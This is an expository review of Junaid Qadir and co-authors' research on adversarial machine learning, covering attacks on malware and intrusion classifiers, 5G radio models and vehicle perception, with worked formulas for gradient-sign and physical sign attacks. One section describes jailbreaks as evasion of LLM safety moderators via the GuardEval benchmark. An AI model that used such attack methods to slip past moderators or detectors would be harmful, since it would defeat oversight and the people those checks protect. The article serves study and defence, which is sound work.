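# Junaid Qadir's research on the adversarial robustness of machine learning

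## The research programme and the ideas it rests on

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a machine learning system fail, and of what its builders can do about it. A model that classifies photographs, network traffic or X-rays may be right on nearly every ordinary input and still misclassify one that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Junaid Qadir, a professor of computer engineering at Qatar University in Doha, took up the problem in 2018 with a small group of co-authors. They asked what it would mean for communications networks, road vehicles and medicine, where engineers were beginning to let such models make decisions.

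Qadir came to the subject from networking. He completed a doctorate on wireless mesh networks at the University of New South Wales in 2008 and spent more than seven years at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Pakistan. In December 2015 he moved to Lahore, according to the Information Technology University's page *Dr. Junaid Qadir*. Attacks on machine learning make up a small part of that page's publication list, which also includes work on rural internet access, cognitive radio and teaching methods.

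His main co-authors were Muhammad Usama and Adnan Qayyum, both at the same university, and Ala Al-Fuqaha, who was at Western Michigan University in 2018 and at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha by 2019. Usama is first author of most of the network papers and Qayyum of the two surveys.

The work on networks came first. In *Adversarial Attacks on Cognitive Self-Organizing Networks*, presented at a workshop in October 2018, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha attacked a malware classifier as a stand-in for the machine learning that a cognitive network uses to configure, manage and protect itself. Several short papers followed in 2019. The June papers dealt with traffic classification and intrusion detection, and the August papers with cellular networks and with recognising how a radio signal encodes its data. A magazine article that year discussed whether insecure machine learning could become the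 Achilles' heel of cognitive networks.

*Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) then extended the research to cars. The survey was posted in May 2019, and *IEEE Communications Surveys and Tutorials* accepted it in February 2020. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) did the same for medicine. It appeared as a preprint in January 2020 and in a journal issue in 2021.

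### The plan the surveys share

Each survey diagrams its field's machine learning pipeline, from collecting data through training a model to acting on its output, and marks how each stage can fail. It then classifies known attacks and defences and ends with a list of unsolved problems.

For vehicles, the pipeline has four stages. Cameras, radar and radio messages from other vehicles supply the data, software cleans the data and extracts features, a model trains on those features, and the car acts, for instance by stopping at a sign. Qayyum and colleagues identify three points an attacker can target: the collection and processing of data, the model or its training, and the output.

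The hospital pipeline treats labelling and deployment as separate stages, and most of the failures in it can happen without an attacker. A patient may move during a scan, a trainee may mislabel an image, or a model trained on one imaging centre's pictures may be used on another's. The last of these is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Qayyum and colleagues put accidents and attacks on one diagram, which makes robustness a property of the whole system. This approach loses some focus, since better labelling does not protect a finished model from someone who tampers with its inputs.

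Qadir and his co-authors classify attacks along three axes from earlier literature. The first, influence, is whether the attacker changes the training data or only exploits the finished model. The second, specificity, is whether the attack targets a chosen input or group of inputs, or tries to make the model fail in general. The third is the type of security violation. Getting a harmful message past a filter violates integrity, while making the filter block ordinary messages violates availability. The healthcare survey adds the exposure of private data. The researchers group defences by whether the defender modifies the data, modifies the model or adds a second model beside it. Both lists of open problems include interpretable models and learning from data spread across many vehicles or hospitals.

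Very little of the underlying science in these surveys is new. Their main contribution is to organise it by field of use. Qayyum and colleagues compare their vehicle survey with eight earlier papers. Three of these cover vehicles but not adversarial machine learning. The other five cover the security of machine learning, and only one of them, on computer vision, touches on autonomous cars. By that count, an automotive engineer had no single place to find out whether results on photographs mattered for a car.

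### How a small alteration fools a model

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a class f(x). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is the perturbation, written δ. In the vehicle survey, Qayyum and colleagues define the adversarial example x* as follows:

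x* = x + argmin_δ { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) = t }

The attacker finds the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model f return a chosen class t, and adds it to the original input x. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, t might be "speed limit". An attacker who will accept any wrong answer only needs f(x + δ) to differ from the correct class.

The bars around δ denote its size, which can be measured in several ways. L0 counts how many inputs have changed, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single input. Turning one black pixel white is a tiny change under L0 but a huge one under L∞, while a faint tint over the whole picture is huge under L0 and tiny under L∞. None of these measures is the same as how noticeable a change is to a person.

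The survey's formal definition requires a perturbation that people cannot perceive, but the survey also describes a looser scheme from Gilmer and colleagues, in which the attacker may only have to preserve the content of the input or avoid suspicion, or may face no constraint at all. The looser conditions seem to be the relevant ones for malware and network packets, because nobody looks at the bytes but the altered file still has to run.

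Finding the smallest perturbation exactly becomes very expensive as the problem grows, so most attackers search locally, using the model's gradient. Any perturbation that works sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. (The survey has "lower bound" here, which is right for the neighbouring problem of maximising the model's error within a fixed limit, but not for the formula above.)

The best-known shortcut is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which Usama and colleagues used in their network experiments. During training, an engineer measures the model's error with a loss function J and adjusts the model's parameters to bring it down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up:

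x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, l))

Here l is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input, the rate at which the loss rises as that input increases. The attacker uses only the signs of these rates, moving every input by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is nearly linear over so short a distance, no other perturbation that changes each input by at most ε raises the loss further. The method is called "fast" because it needs only one gradient calculation.

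The method solves a slightly different problem from the one in the definition, because it fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and aims at no particular class. Usama and colleagues therefore call it non-targeted. The vehicle survey's table of attacks lists it as targeted, which is correct only for a variant that steps towards a chosen class.

An invented example, for illustration only, makes the arithmetic visible. Take a model that multiplies each of 784 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "malicious" if the total is above zero. (A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and that is the format in the 2018 network paper.) Suppose that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05, that the inputs all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a certain file scores +3. The attacker may change each input by ε = 0.1. Lowering an input whose weight is positive,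 or raising one whose weight is negative, takes 0.1 times the size of that weight off the score. All 784 changes together take off

784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

and the score drops from +3 to −0.92. The model now passes the file as harmless.

Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the changes would cancel out. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.05, the typical shift would be √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14, one twenty-eighth of the deliberate one. The gap widens with more inputs, because the deliberate shift grows in proportion to their number and the random shift only in proportion to its square root. High accuracy on noisy data is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker.

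Deep neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for much the same calculation to apply. Qadir and his co-authors are vaguer about the cause. Usama and colleagues attribute the weakness to generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The vehicle survey lists a learning process that people cannot interpret, imperfect training, and jumps in the model's response to its inputs. Goodfellow's account is more convincing as far as it goes, because the linear model above fails even though it is easy to interpret and has no such jumps.

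### Terms for attacks and defences

In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs a finished model receives in use, as in the example above. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before or while the model learns. In the vehicle survey, Qayyum and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with early work on both. One of their attacks poisoned support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and another used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues found that minimal changes to an image can fool deep neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues had already worked out how to evade a linear spam filter in 2004, before the deep learning boom.

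In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internal workings, and sends inputs and observes the outputs as an ordinary user would.

The fast gradient sign method needs the model's gradient, which an attacker without inside knowledge can't compute directly. But adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it, and send the resulting examples to the real target, as Papernot and colleagues did. It is less clear how different the two models' training data can be. According to one passage of the vehicle survey, transfer depends on the models having learned from similar data, but according to another, it works even when the data come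 from a completely different distribution. The authors report no experiment of their own that would settle the question.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim of robustness means little without one, because any defence looks good against an attacker who can do nothing. Usama and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to lower the classifier's accuracy with small perturbations, who may know its architecture and settings but cannot change them, and who acts only after training. The vehicle survey begins with four more basic questions: what the system is and who has a stake in it, what it is for, what can go wrong, and what must stay true even when something goes wrong. The last is arguably the most useful for a car, because a misread sign matters far less if the vehicle still stops for pedestrians.

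Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as the fast gradient sign method. It works best against the kind of attack that generated the examples. Usama and colleagues encountered this limit with their malware classifier.

### Later work on language models

Qadir's interests have shifted since he moved to Qatar. According to the IEEE Education Society's profile *Junaid Qadir*, he has published more than 250 peer-reviewed articles, and his core interests are human-centred AI, AI ethics, and the use of AI in education and healthcare. A speaker's biography, *Professor Junaid Qadir*, adds engineering education, but neither source mentions adversarial machine learning.

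He still does some work on the subject. With Al-Fuqaha and six others, he co-wrote *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026), first titled *GuardEval*. The paper reports tests of moderators, which are models that label what a user types to a chatbot, or what the chatbot replies, as safe or unsafe. A user who words a harmful request so that the moderator lets it through, known as a jailbreak, is in effect carrying out an evasion attack on text instead of images.

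GuardEval merges 13 existing datasets into a collection of 166,488 prompts and 64,484 responses. The authors kept the original annotations, mapped them to "safe" or "unsafe", and preserved 106 finer categories. The test set of nearly 6,700 samples uses only the two-way label. The authors also trained a moderator, GGuard, on the collection, starting from Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They compared moderators by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives both classes equal weight. On the benchmark's prompts, GGuard scored 0.832, Google's ShieldGemma 0.713, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation tool 0.641, and Meta's Llama Guard 0.614. The authors set ShieldGemma aside because they found its scores unpredictable.

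GGuard had an advantage on GuardEval because it was trained on data from the same 13 sources. WildGuard, a rival moderator, scored 0.278 on GuardEval but 0.889 on its own dataset, where it beat GGuard's 0.860. This suggests that such an advantage can be large. However, random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced two-way test, so a mismatch of labels or output formats may explain part of WildGuard's low score. Machlovi and colleagues also report that GGuard led on datasets from outside the collection.

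The authors exclude demographic audits from their evaluation, although the paper's original title mentioned fairness. They test robustness on a range of datasets, some of which contain jailbreak prompts, and describe this treatment as partial. It is a milder test than the one Usama and colleagues ran in 2018, when they computed each perturbation against the model they were attacking.

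## Attacks on machine learning that runs computer networks

In 2018 network engineers had no standard design for a cognitive network, so Usama and colleagues attacked substitutes for one. They started with a malware classifier, then attacked an intrusion detector, a traffic classifier and parts of a 5G radio.

### The malware experiment

A program file is a string of bytes, and if each byte sets the brightness of one pixel, the file becomes a greyscale picture. Programs from the same malware family tend to produce pictures with similar textures. Usama and colleagues shrank a public collection of 9,458 such pictures, from 25 families, to 28 by 28 pixels each. They trained a convolutional neural network, the standard kind for images, on 70% of them and tested it on the rest.

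The researchers then altered the test pictures, using full knowledge of the network. The fast gradient sign method cut accuracy from 98.39% to 1.87%. An iterative version, which takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient each time, cut it from 97.22% to 0.90%. A third attack, which changes only the most influential pixels, reduced accuracy to about 8%. It altered 88% of the pixels on average, whereas its inventors had needed to alter about 4% of the inputs on other data.

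All 25 classes in the first test are malware families, so a file that fools the classifier is put in the wrong family, not labelled harmless. The attack would mislead an analyst who relied on the family labels, but the test does not show malware getting past a filter. Usama and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a rise in the attacker's chance of evading the classifier from 1% to 97%.

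With the largest perturbation (ε = 0.3) and 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, adversarial training restored accuracy to 97.43% against the one-step attack but only to 31% against the iterative one. Accuracy against the iterative attack was higher with smaller perturbations, at 47% for ε = 0.2 and 77% for ε = 0.1. The authors infer from this gap an arms race in which defenders train against the attacks they know, attackers switch to another, and defenders have to start again.

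The researchers extrapolate an arms race from a single round of attack and defence. Whether their result supports this depends on which adversarial examples they used in training, which the tables do not specify. If they trained only on one-step examples, the 31% shows a new attack beating an old defence, which is how they seem to read it. If they also trained on iterative examples, the defence failed against an attack it had been trained to resist, which is a worse problem than an arms race.

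### Intrusion detection and mail traffic

*The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019), a magazine article on the vulnerability of cognitive networks, moved from classifiers of programs to classifiers of network traffic. Traffic classifiers work on features rather than raw packets. Features are numbers that software computes to summarise each connection, such as its duration and the bytes sent.

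The researchers trained a support vector machine and a neural network to tell normal traffic from denial-of-service traffic, in which an attacker floods a machine until it cannot serve anyone else. They used NSL-KDD, a public benchmark, which had 118 features after preprocessing. With full knowledge of the models, they shifted the attack records towards normal traffic on the features that best separate the two classes. Changing two features by less than 0.01 reduced the support vector machine's detection of denial-of-service traffic to below 1% and cut the neural network's by 70.7%.

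They altered 7,460 records. NSL-KDD's test set has 7,457 denial-of-service records, according to *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018), so this was essentially all of them.

The mail results need more care. Here the two models sorted traffic into ten classes, and the attack aimed to make them mistake mail for anything else. The article reports that accuracy on the mail class fell from 85% to about 24% for the support vector machine and from 96% to 11% for the neural network. But the test set contained 5,700 mail samples, and the researchers altered only 700 of them. Even if the models had classified all 700 correctly before the attack and none afterwards, accuracy on the class would have fallen by only

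700 / 5,700 = 12.3 percentage points

That would leave the support vector machine at about 73% and the neural network at about 84%. The figures of 24% and 11% must therefore describe the altered samples alone. They show a strong attack, but the paper does not explain how the 700 samples were chosen. Selecting easy cases would make the attack look stronger than it is.

### Average case and worst case

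Usama and colleagues conclude that, in general, accuracy measures a model's average performance, assuming future inputs will resemble the training data. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption by looking for the inputs on which the model does worst. The defender has to protect every point because the attacker needs only one weak spot.

The difference is easy to write down. With f for the model, l for the correct label and δ for the perturbation, as before:

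average-case accuracy = share of inputs x with f(x) = l

worst-case accuracy = share of inputs x with f(x + δ) = l for every permitted δ

The malware classifier's average-case accuracy was 98.39%. One attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 1.87%. A stronger attack might reduce it further, so the worst-case accuracy for changes of that size was at most 1.87%.

The authors propose three further metrics:

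- Inference stability compares the distribution of the model's outputs before and after an attack.
- Classification accuracy variance is the variance of the model's accuracy before and after an attack.
- The misclassification ratio measures how many adversarial examples end up in arbitrary classes.

These three measures are less of an advance than the argument behind them. All three depend on which attack the tester runs, so a weak attack produces a reassuring score. The variance of two accuracy figures is only their squared difference multiplied by a constant. Inference stability can miss errors entirely if the tester compares only the overall mix of answers. For example, the mix would stay the same if an attack made the model classify 100 mail flows as web traffic and 100 web flows as mail.

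### The 5G follow-up

The Lahore group then studied mobile networks with two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh. In *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020) attacked three models that handle radio signals, and all three performed worse.

The first model recognises which of eight digital schemes a signal uses to encode its data. A white-box attack noticeably reduced its accuracy. The second is a transmitter and receiver that engineers train together as one neural network. A white-box attack on it increased the number of corrupted data blocks, and often did more damage than conventional jamming.

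The third model is a similar pair, but its transmitter learns by trial and error from noisy feedback. The researchers attacked it as a black box, reusing 200 perturbations that had worked on the second model. They ran the system for 600 rounds and attacked between rounds 200 and 400. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80%, then recovered.

The paper attributes the recovery to the feedback and the system's ability to adapt. The experiment cannot establish that, because the researchers stopped the attack at round 400, and a receiver that had learned nothing would also have recovered. A longer attack would have been a better test.

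They acknowledge that their models ran in favourable laboratory conditions and that few machine learning models are used in working mobile networks. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, also faced a shortage of 5G equipment to test. They proposed a kind of attack that does not require breaking into the 5G system, and assessed it on six planned uses of machine learning.

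### Whether the altered data still works

An attacker who changes a row of traffic statistics also needs real packets that would produce the new numbers, whereas a photograph with changed pixels is still a photograph.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects z, such as programs or network flows. A function φ maps each object to a feature vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. An attack in feature space finds a vector x + δ that fools the model. The attacker then has to find a real object z′ for which φ(z′) is close to x + δ, which is hard because φ usually has no inverse.

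The object also has to meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the altered object must still do its job and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning of the data before the model receives it. Real changes also have side effects. For example, lengthening one packet to raise the maximum packet length also raises the average and the total, which may push the model's answer away from the one the attacker wants. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), success rates in feature space therefore systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve.

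In *COPYCAT*, Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019) tested five standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, on classifiers that detect malware from images of programs. Across two sets of images, the attacks fooled the classifiers more than 93% of the time, but none of the altered programs would run.

Usama and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that they changed only padding and uninitialised data, which a program can lose without harm. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that altered 88% of the pixels on average. Shrinking the pictures to 784 pixels is a further obstacle, because nobody can rebuild a program when each pixel stands for many bytes, about 128 in the case of a 100,000-byte file.

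The broader claim that such classifiers are fragile has held up better than the experiment. Khormali and colleagues also added material that never runs to programs they otherwise left intact. All of these files still worked, and the classifiers mislabelled up to 98.9% of the Windows files and 96.5% of those for internet-connected devices. Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection* that simple preprocessing can remove such additions. The attack they designed to survive that filtering succeeded 98% of the time. Pierazzi and colleagues produced working Android malware, usually within minutes per app, that evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it.

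The traffic results are harder to assess because the 2019 article does not name the two altered features. NSL-KDD has 41 features before preprocessing. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, counts 20 that a sender directly controls, 9 that a sender can influence, and 12 that a sender cannot control, such as the number of bytes the target sends back. If either altered feature is among the 12, the attack is impossible as described.

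Usama and colleagues kept each change below 0.01 so that the traffic would still work, but this limit does not guarantee that. Many of the 118 columns are probably yes-or-no entries for categories such as the protocol, and no packet can be 99% one protocol. If a byte count ranges from zero to a million before scaling, a change of 0.01 means 10,000 bytes.

Later studies have tried attacks on actual traffic, with mixed results. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that one attack's perturbations lost their effect once the researchers saved the traffic to a capture file and read it back. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites a more successful attack, which changes only outgoing packets and evaded most of the classifiers it was tested on at least 64.2% of the time. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based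 Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes an attack that gets past defences such as adversarial training on features. Those defences assume that the features change only slightly, but a small change to the traffic can change them a lot.

The data are a separate weakness. NSL-KDD derives from traffic that DARPA, the US defence research agency, simulated for a fictional air force base in 1998. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, list complaints about its validity, its labels and its unrealistically obvious attacks. They advise against using this family of datasets as a benchmark, though many researchers still do. The 2019 figures are therefore weak evidence of how a detector trained on current traffic would perform.

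### Whether real attackers use such methods

In 2010 the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson thought that exploiting the details of a machine learning system would take an attacker too much time and skill. Usama and colleagues reply that this was probably right then but no longer is, because anyone can now reuse a published attack with little effort. Their reply is convincing about the mathematics, but they don't address the effort of learning enough about the target and turning the solution into working traffic.

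In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for cases in the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures and harms involving AI, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the pages the researchers examined used tricks that attackers have known for decades.

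They attribute this to cost, since an attacker will use the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

However, the 9,000 pages include only those the detector was unsure about. A fully successful adversarial example would leave the detector confident and wrong, so nobody would send that page for review. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

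White-box access looks especially unlikely for intrusion detection. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) argue that outsiders cannot normally see such a system's verdicts, let alone its gradients. In a version revised in March 2026, they examine three approaches that come closer to being practical and find a problem with each. One of these, training a substitute model, assumed access to half of the target's training data.

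*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) favours a simpler option, changing the traffic without any knowledge of the model. But elShehaby and Matrawy say these changes can make the traffic easier to detect.

The same two researchers tested attacks on detectors that the defender keeps retraining. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors, whose accuracy dropped sharply on the first day. After one day's retraining on ordinary new data, the detectors' accuracy was above 90% against attacks based on the old gradients. The test covers only three days and an attacker with outdated knowledge, whereas an attacker with continuing access could recalculate the gradients.

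White-box access is sometimes realistic, though. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, which uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type and route it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was running. The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file, and they got working malware through the full Gmail pipeline in tests on their own accounts. Google has since deployed a defence that requires an attacker with ample resources to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20% of cases.

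The study suggests that gradient methods can be useful outside the laboratory, though Nasr and colleagues agree that very few real attackers have used them. It also suggests that how a system is deployed matters more than the choice of algorithm, since the attack depended on a public component in a private system.

Network operators have been slower to adopt such models. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that neural networks are still rarely used in practice for intrusion detection, partly because of doubts about their robustness. Researchers are already testing language models for the job, and these have similar weaknesses. Li built adversarial examples on a separate model, without querying the targets, and changed only features that a sender directly controls. On all five datasets, the language models were fooled more often than the average of two conventional classifiers. Compared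 with one of those classifiers, a decision-tree model called LightGBM, the language models were more vulnerable on two datasets, about equally vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on one. Li did not check whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack.

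## Self-driving and connected vehicles

In their 2019 survey, Qayyum and colleagues collected attacks on self-driving and connected vehicles. Some use an object, such as a printed sign or a sticker, that has to keep fooling a camera as the distance, angle and light change. Others target the messages that vehicles exchange.

### One altered sign, four modules

The survey divides the machine learning in a self-driving car into four modules. Perception recognises the objects around the car, prediction estimates how they will move, planning chooses a path, and control steers, accelerates and brakes.

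Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the perception module fails to detect it. The prediction module may still forecast correctly where the other cars are heading, but the planning module has no data about the sign, so it treats the junction as open road and the control module maintains speed. These three modules may all be working perfectly on the information they receive. The car may still recover if a stored map includes the stop sign, or if the radar detects a crossing car in time for the planner to brake.

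In some cars, a single network turns camera images directly into a steering angle, so there is no separate reading of a road sign for another module to check. Qayyum and colleagues describe an attack on this type of controller, f, in which the attacker changes the image x into x′ so that f(x′) is as far as possible from the correct angle.

### False messages from a trusted vehicle

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration to each other and to roadside units. A car can use these messages to detect hazards that its cameras can't see, but an attacker can also send it false ones without going near a road sign. The attacker might report a car that isn't there, replay an old message, or pose as many vehicles at once (a Sybil attack).

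Cryptography keeps out most outsiders. A central authority gives each vehicle a certificate, the vehicle signs its messages, and receivers check that nobody has altered them. A random number tied to the time of sending lets receivers detect replayed messages. However, these checks don't show whether a message is true, so an attacker who takes over a vehicle with a valid certificate can send false reports that pass them all.

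For this case, Qayyum and colleagues suggest anomaly detection, which learns what normal messages look like and flags the rest. But the detector is also a machine learning model, so attackers can presumably evade it, as they can the intrusion detectors in computer networks. Once someone has identified the vehicle, the authority can also revoke its certificate. Identification is likely to be harder when vehicles use changing pseudonyms to protect their drivers' privacy.

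There is less evidence about attacks on messages between vehicles than about attacks on cameras. None of the ten studies in the survey's main table of attacks on self-driving vehicles involves such messages.

### What the attack figures measured

According to one entry in that table, altered signs fooled a self-driving car's perception system 99.7% of the time. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) reports 99.07%, so the survey's number is probably a misprint. The reported rate comes from digital images, not from tests on a road.

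Their method is more interesting than the headline figure. A perturbation computed for one picture of a sign usually stops working when the camera moves. The researchers therefore looked for one that works on average over many distorted copies of the picture, by minimising

c · (1/B) Σᵢ F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L)

Here τᵢ is a random change of perspective, brightness or resolution, and B is the number of copies. F is low when the model gives the class the attacker wants. The mask M confines the perturbation δ to the sign, and c sets the balance between fooling the model and keeping δ small. The constant L removes any reward for making δ so faint that it would vanish in printing. Random distortions made 3.6% of the resulting images ineffective, compared with 89.75% of those from a standard attack that does not account for distortion.

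Sitawarin and colleagues also printed altered traffic signs and logos and drove past them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. They attacked their own recognition software with full knowledge of its classifier. The software gave the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of the frames where it detected an altered traffic sign and 56.60% of those where it detected an altered logo. They printed only two examples of each kind.

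Their classifier worked on a cropped picture of the sign. An object detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene, which may make it harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that stop signs made to fool a classifier did not fool two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

Within months, *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) overcame that objection with printed stop signs designed specifically to fool Faster R-CNN, using full knowledge of the model. The survey's figure of 93% for this attack comes from 14 of 15 indoor photographs. The drive-by tests were more impressive. In one video, the detector recognised the altered sign in only one of 405 frames, but recognised a real stop sign beside it in all of them. The attack transferred unevenly to other detectors. Six of seven still found one of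 the altered signs in all 15 photographs, while another sign fooled three of the seven in most of them.

The survey also reports that detectors missed signs in nearly 86% of video frames. This matches the laboratory results of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their stop sign poster fooled YOLO in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. It also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed it for, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The survey gives only the indoor result, which is less relevant to cars than the outdoor result.

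The survey gives the steering error for the billboard attack as 26.44 degrees in the text and 23 degrees in the table. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) drove past a 6-by-4-foot board at 20 mph and ran a steering model on the video. They tested two designs, one to push the steering left and one to push it right, in three kinds of light. The largest of the six average errors was 26.44 degrees, at dusk. The 23 probably comes from 23.34, the error the researchers predicted for one design in sunshine. That design produced an error of 8.88 degrees on the road.

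The measured errors in Zhou and colleagues' table are between 32% and 77% of the predicted ones, although the researchers describe them as only slightly smaller in many cases.

They count an error as dangerous if it would take the car a metre off course within a third of a second. With v for the speed, t for the time and Δ for the steering error, the distance is

v · t · sin Δ = 8.94 m/s × 0.33 s × sin 19.8° ≈ 1 metre

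By this measure, 268 of 900 frames were dangerous. The formula assumes that the car instantly travels in the wrong direction, but a real car turns gradually. In addition, a person was driving, so the model's mistakes never affected what the camera recorded next.

No car drove itself in any of the four studies, although the survey describes several of these results as failures of a self-driving car. The studies are good evidence that printed objects seen from a moving car can fool research models, but much weaker evidence about whether a vehicle would crash.

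### Whether the crashes were adversarial

Qayyum and colleagues list six crashes from 2014 to 2018 that they attribute to "unintended adversarial conditions". They say the cars' neural networks created adversarial examples by accident. They are sometimes inconsistent about the details, blaming a 2014 Hyundai crash on the direction of the sun in the text and on rain in the table. Two of the crashes were fatal, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both.

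In May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that was turning across its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the survey, the system could not tell a white truck from a bright sky. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the inattention of the Tesla driver, who relied too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed, because it let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it was not meant for.

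Poor contrast may have contributed, but the investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. In track tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but according to NHTSA, the Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered.

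In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Perception did fail in this case. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 110 metres away at 45 mph, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

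The other failures had little to do with recognising objects. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's software would not brake hard to soften a collision it could not avoid. It left that to the operator, who was looking towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It published these findings six months after the first version of the survey appeared, but the Tesla report had been public since 2017.

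Neither crash was adversarial, because nobody searched for an input that would make the system fail. Distribution shift is a closer description, particularly of the Uber crash, where the car encountered a situation that its software did not allow for. More training data might have helped the software classify the pedestrian, but it would not have restored the emergency braking or made the operator watch the road.

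The most precise term for the Tesla case is "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Qayyum and colleagues explain the term in their survey. They also report advice from SAE, the engineers' body that defines levels of driving automation, that cars should monitor whether they are inside that domain. They do not apply the concept to the crash, but the NTSB did, and it recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

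The survey's list of open problems has a more defensible version of the claim, which is that adversarial examples are the worst case of distribution shift. On that view, an ordinary shift can cause a crash without an attacker, and an attacker can search for the most damaging one.

### Three kinds of defence

By 2019, researchers had found ways around examples of all three kinds of defence in the survey.

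Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it, so that many slightly different images become the same image and an attacker has fewer distinct images to use. In a later study, He and colleagues found it less effective than it had first appeared.

Defensive distillation changes the model by training one network, then training a second on the probabilities that the first assigns to each class. The second network reacts less to very small changes in its input. Carlini and colleagues defeated the defence with three attacks, each based on a different measure of perturbation size. Papernot and colleagues, who had proposed the defence, also defeated it by attacking a substitute model.

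The third approach adds a detector, a second model trained to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both models. Qadir and his colleagues found that adversarial examples designed this way transferred across several defences and detectors, and that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one.

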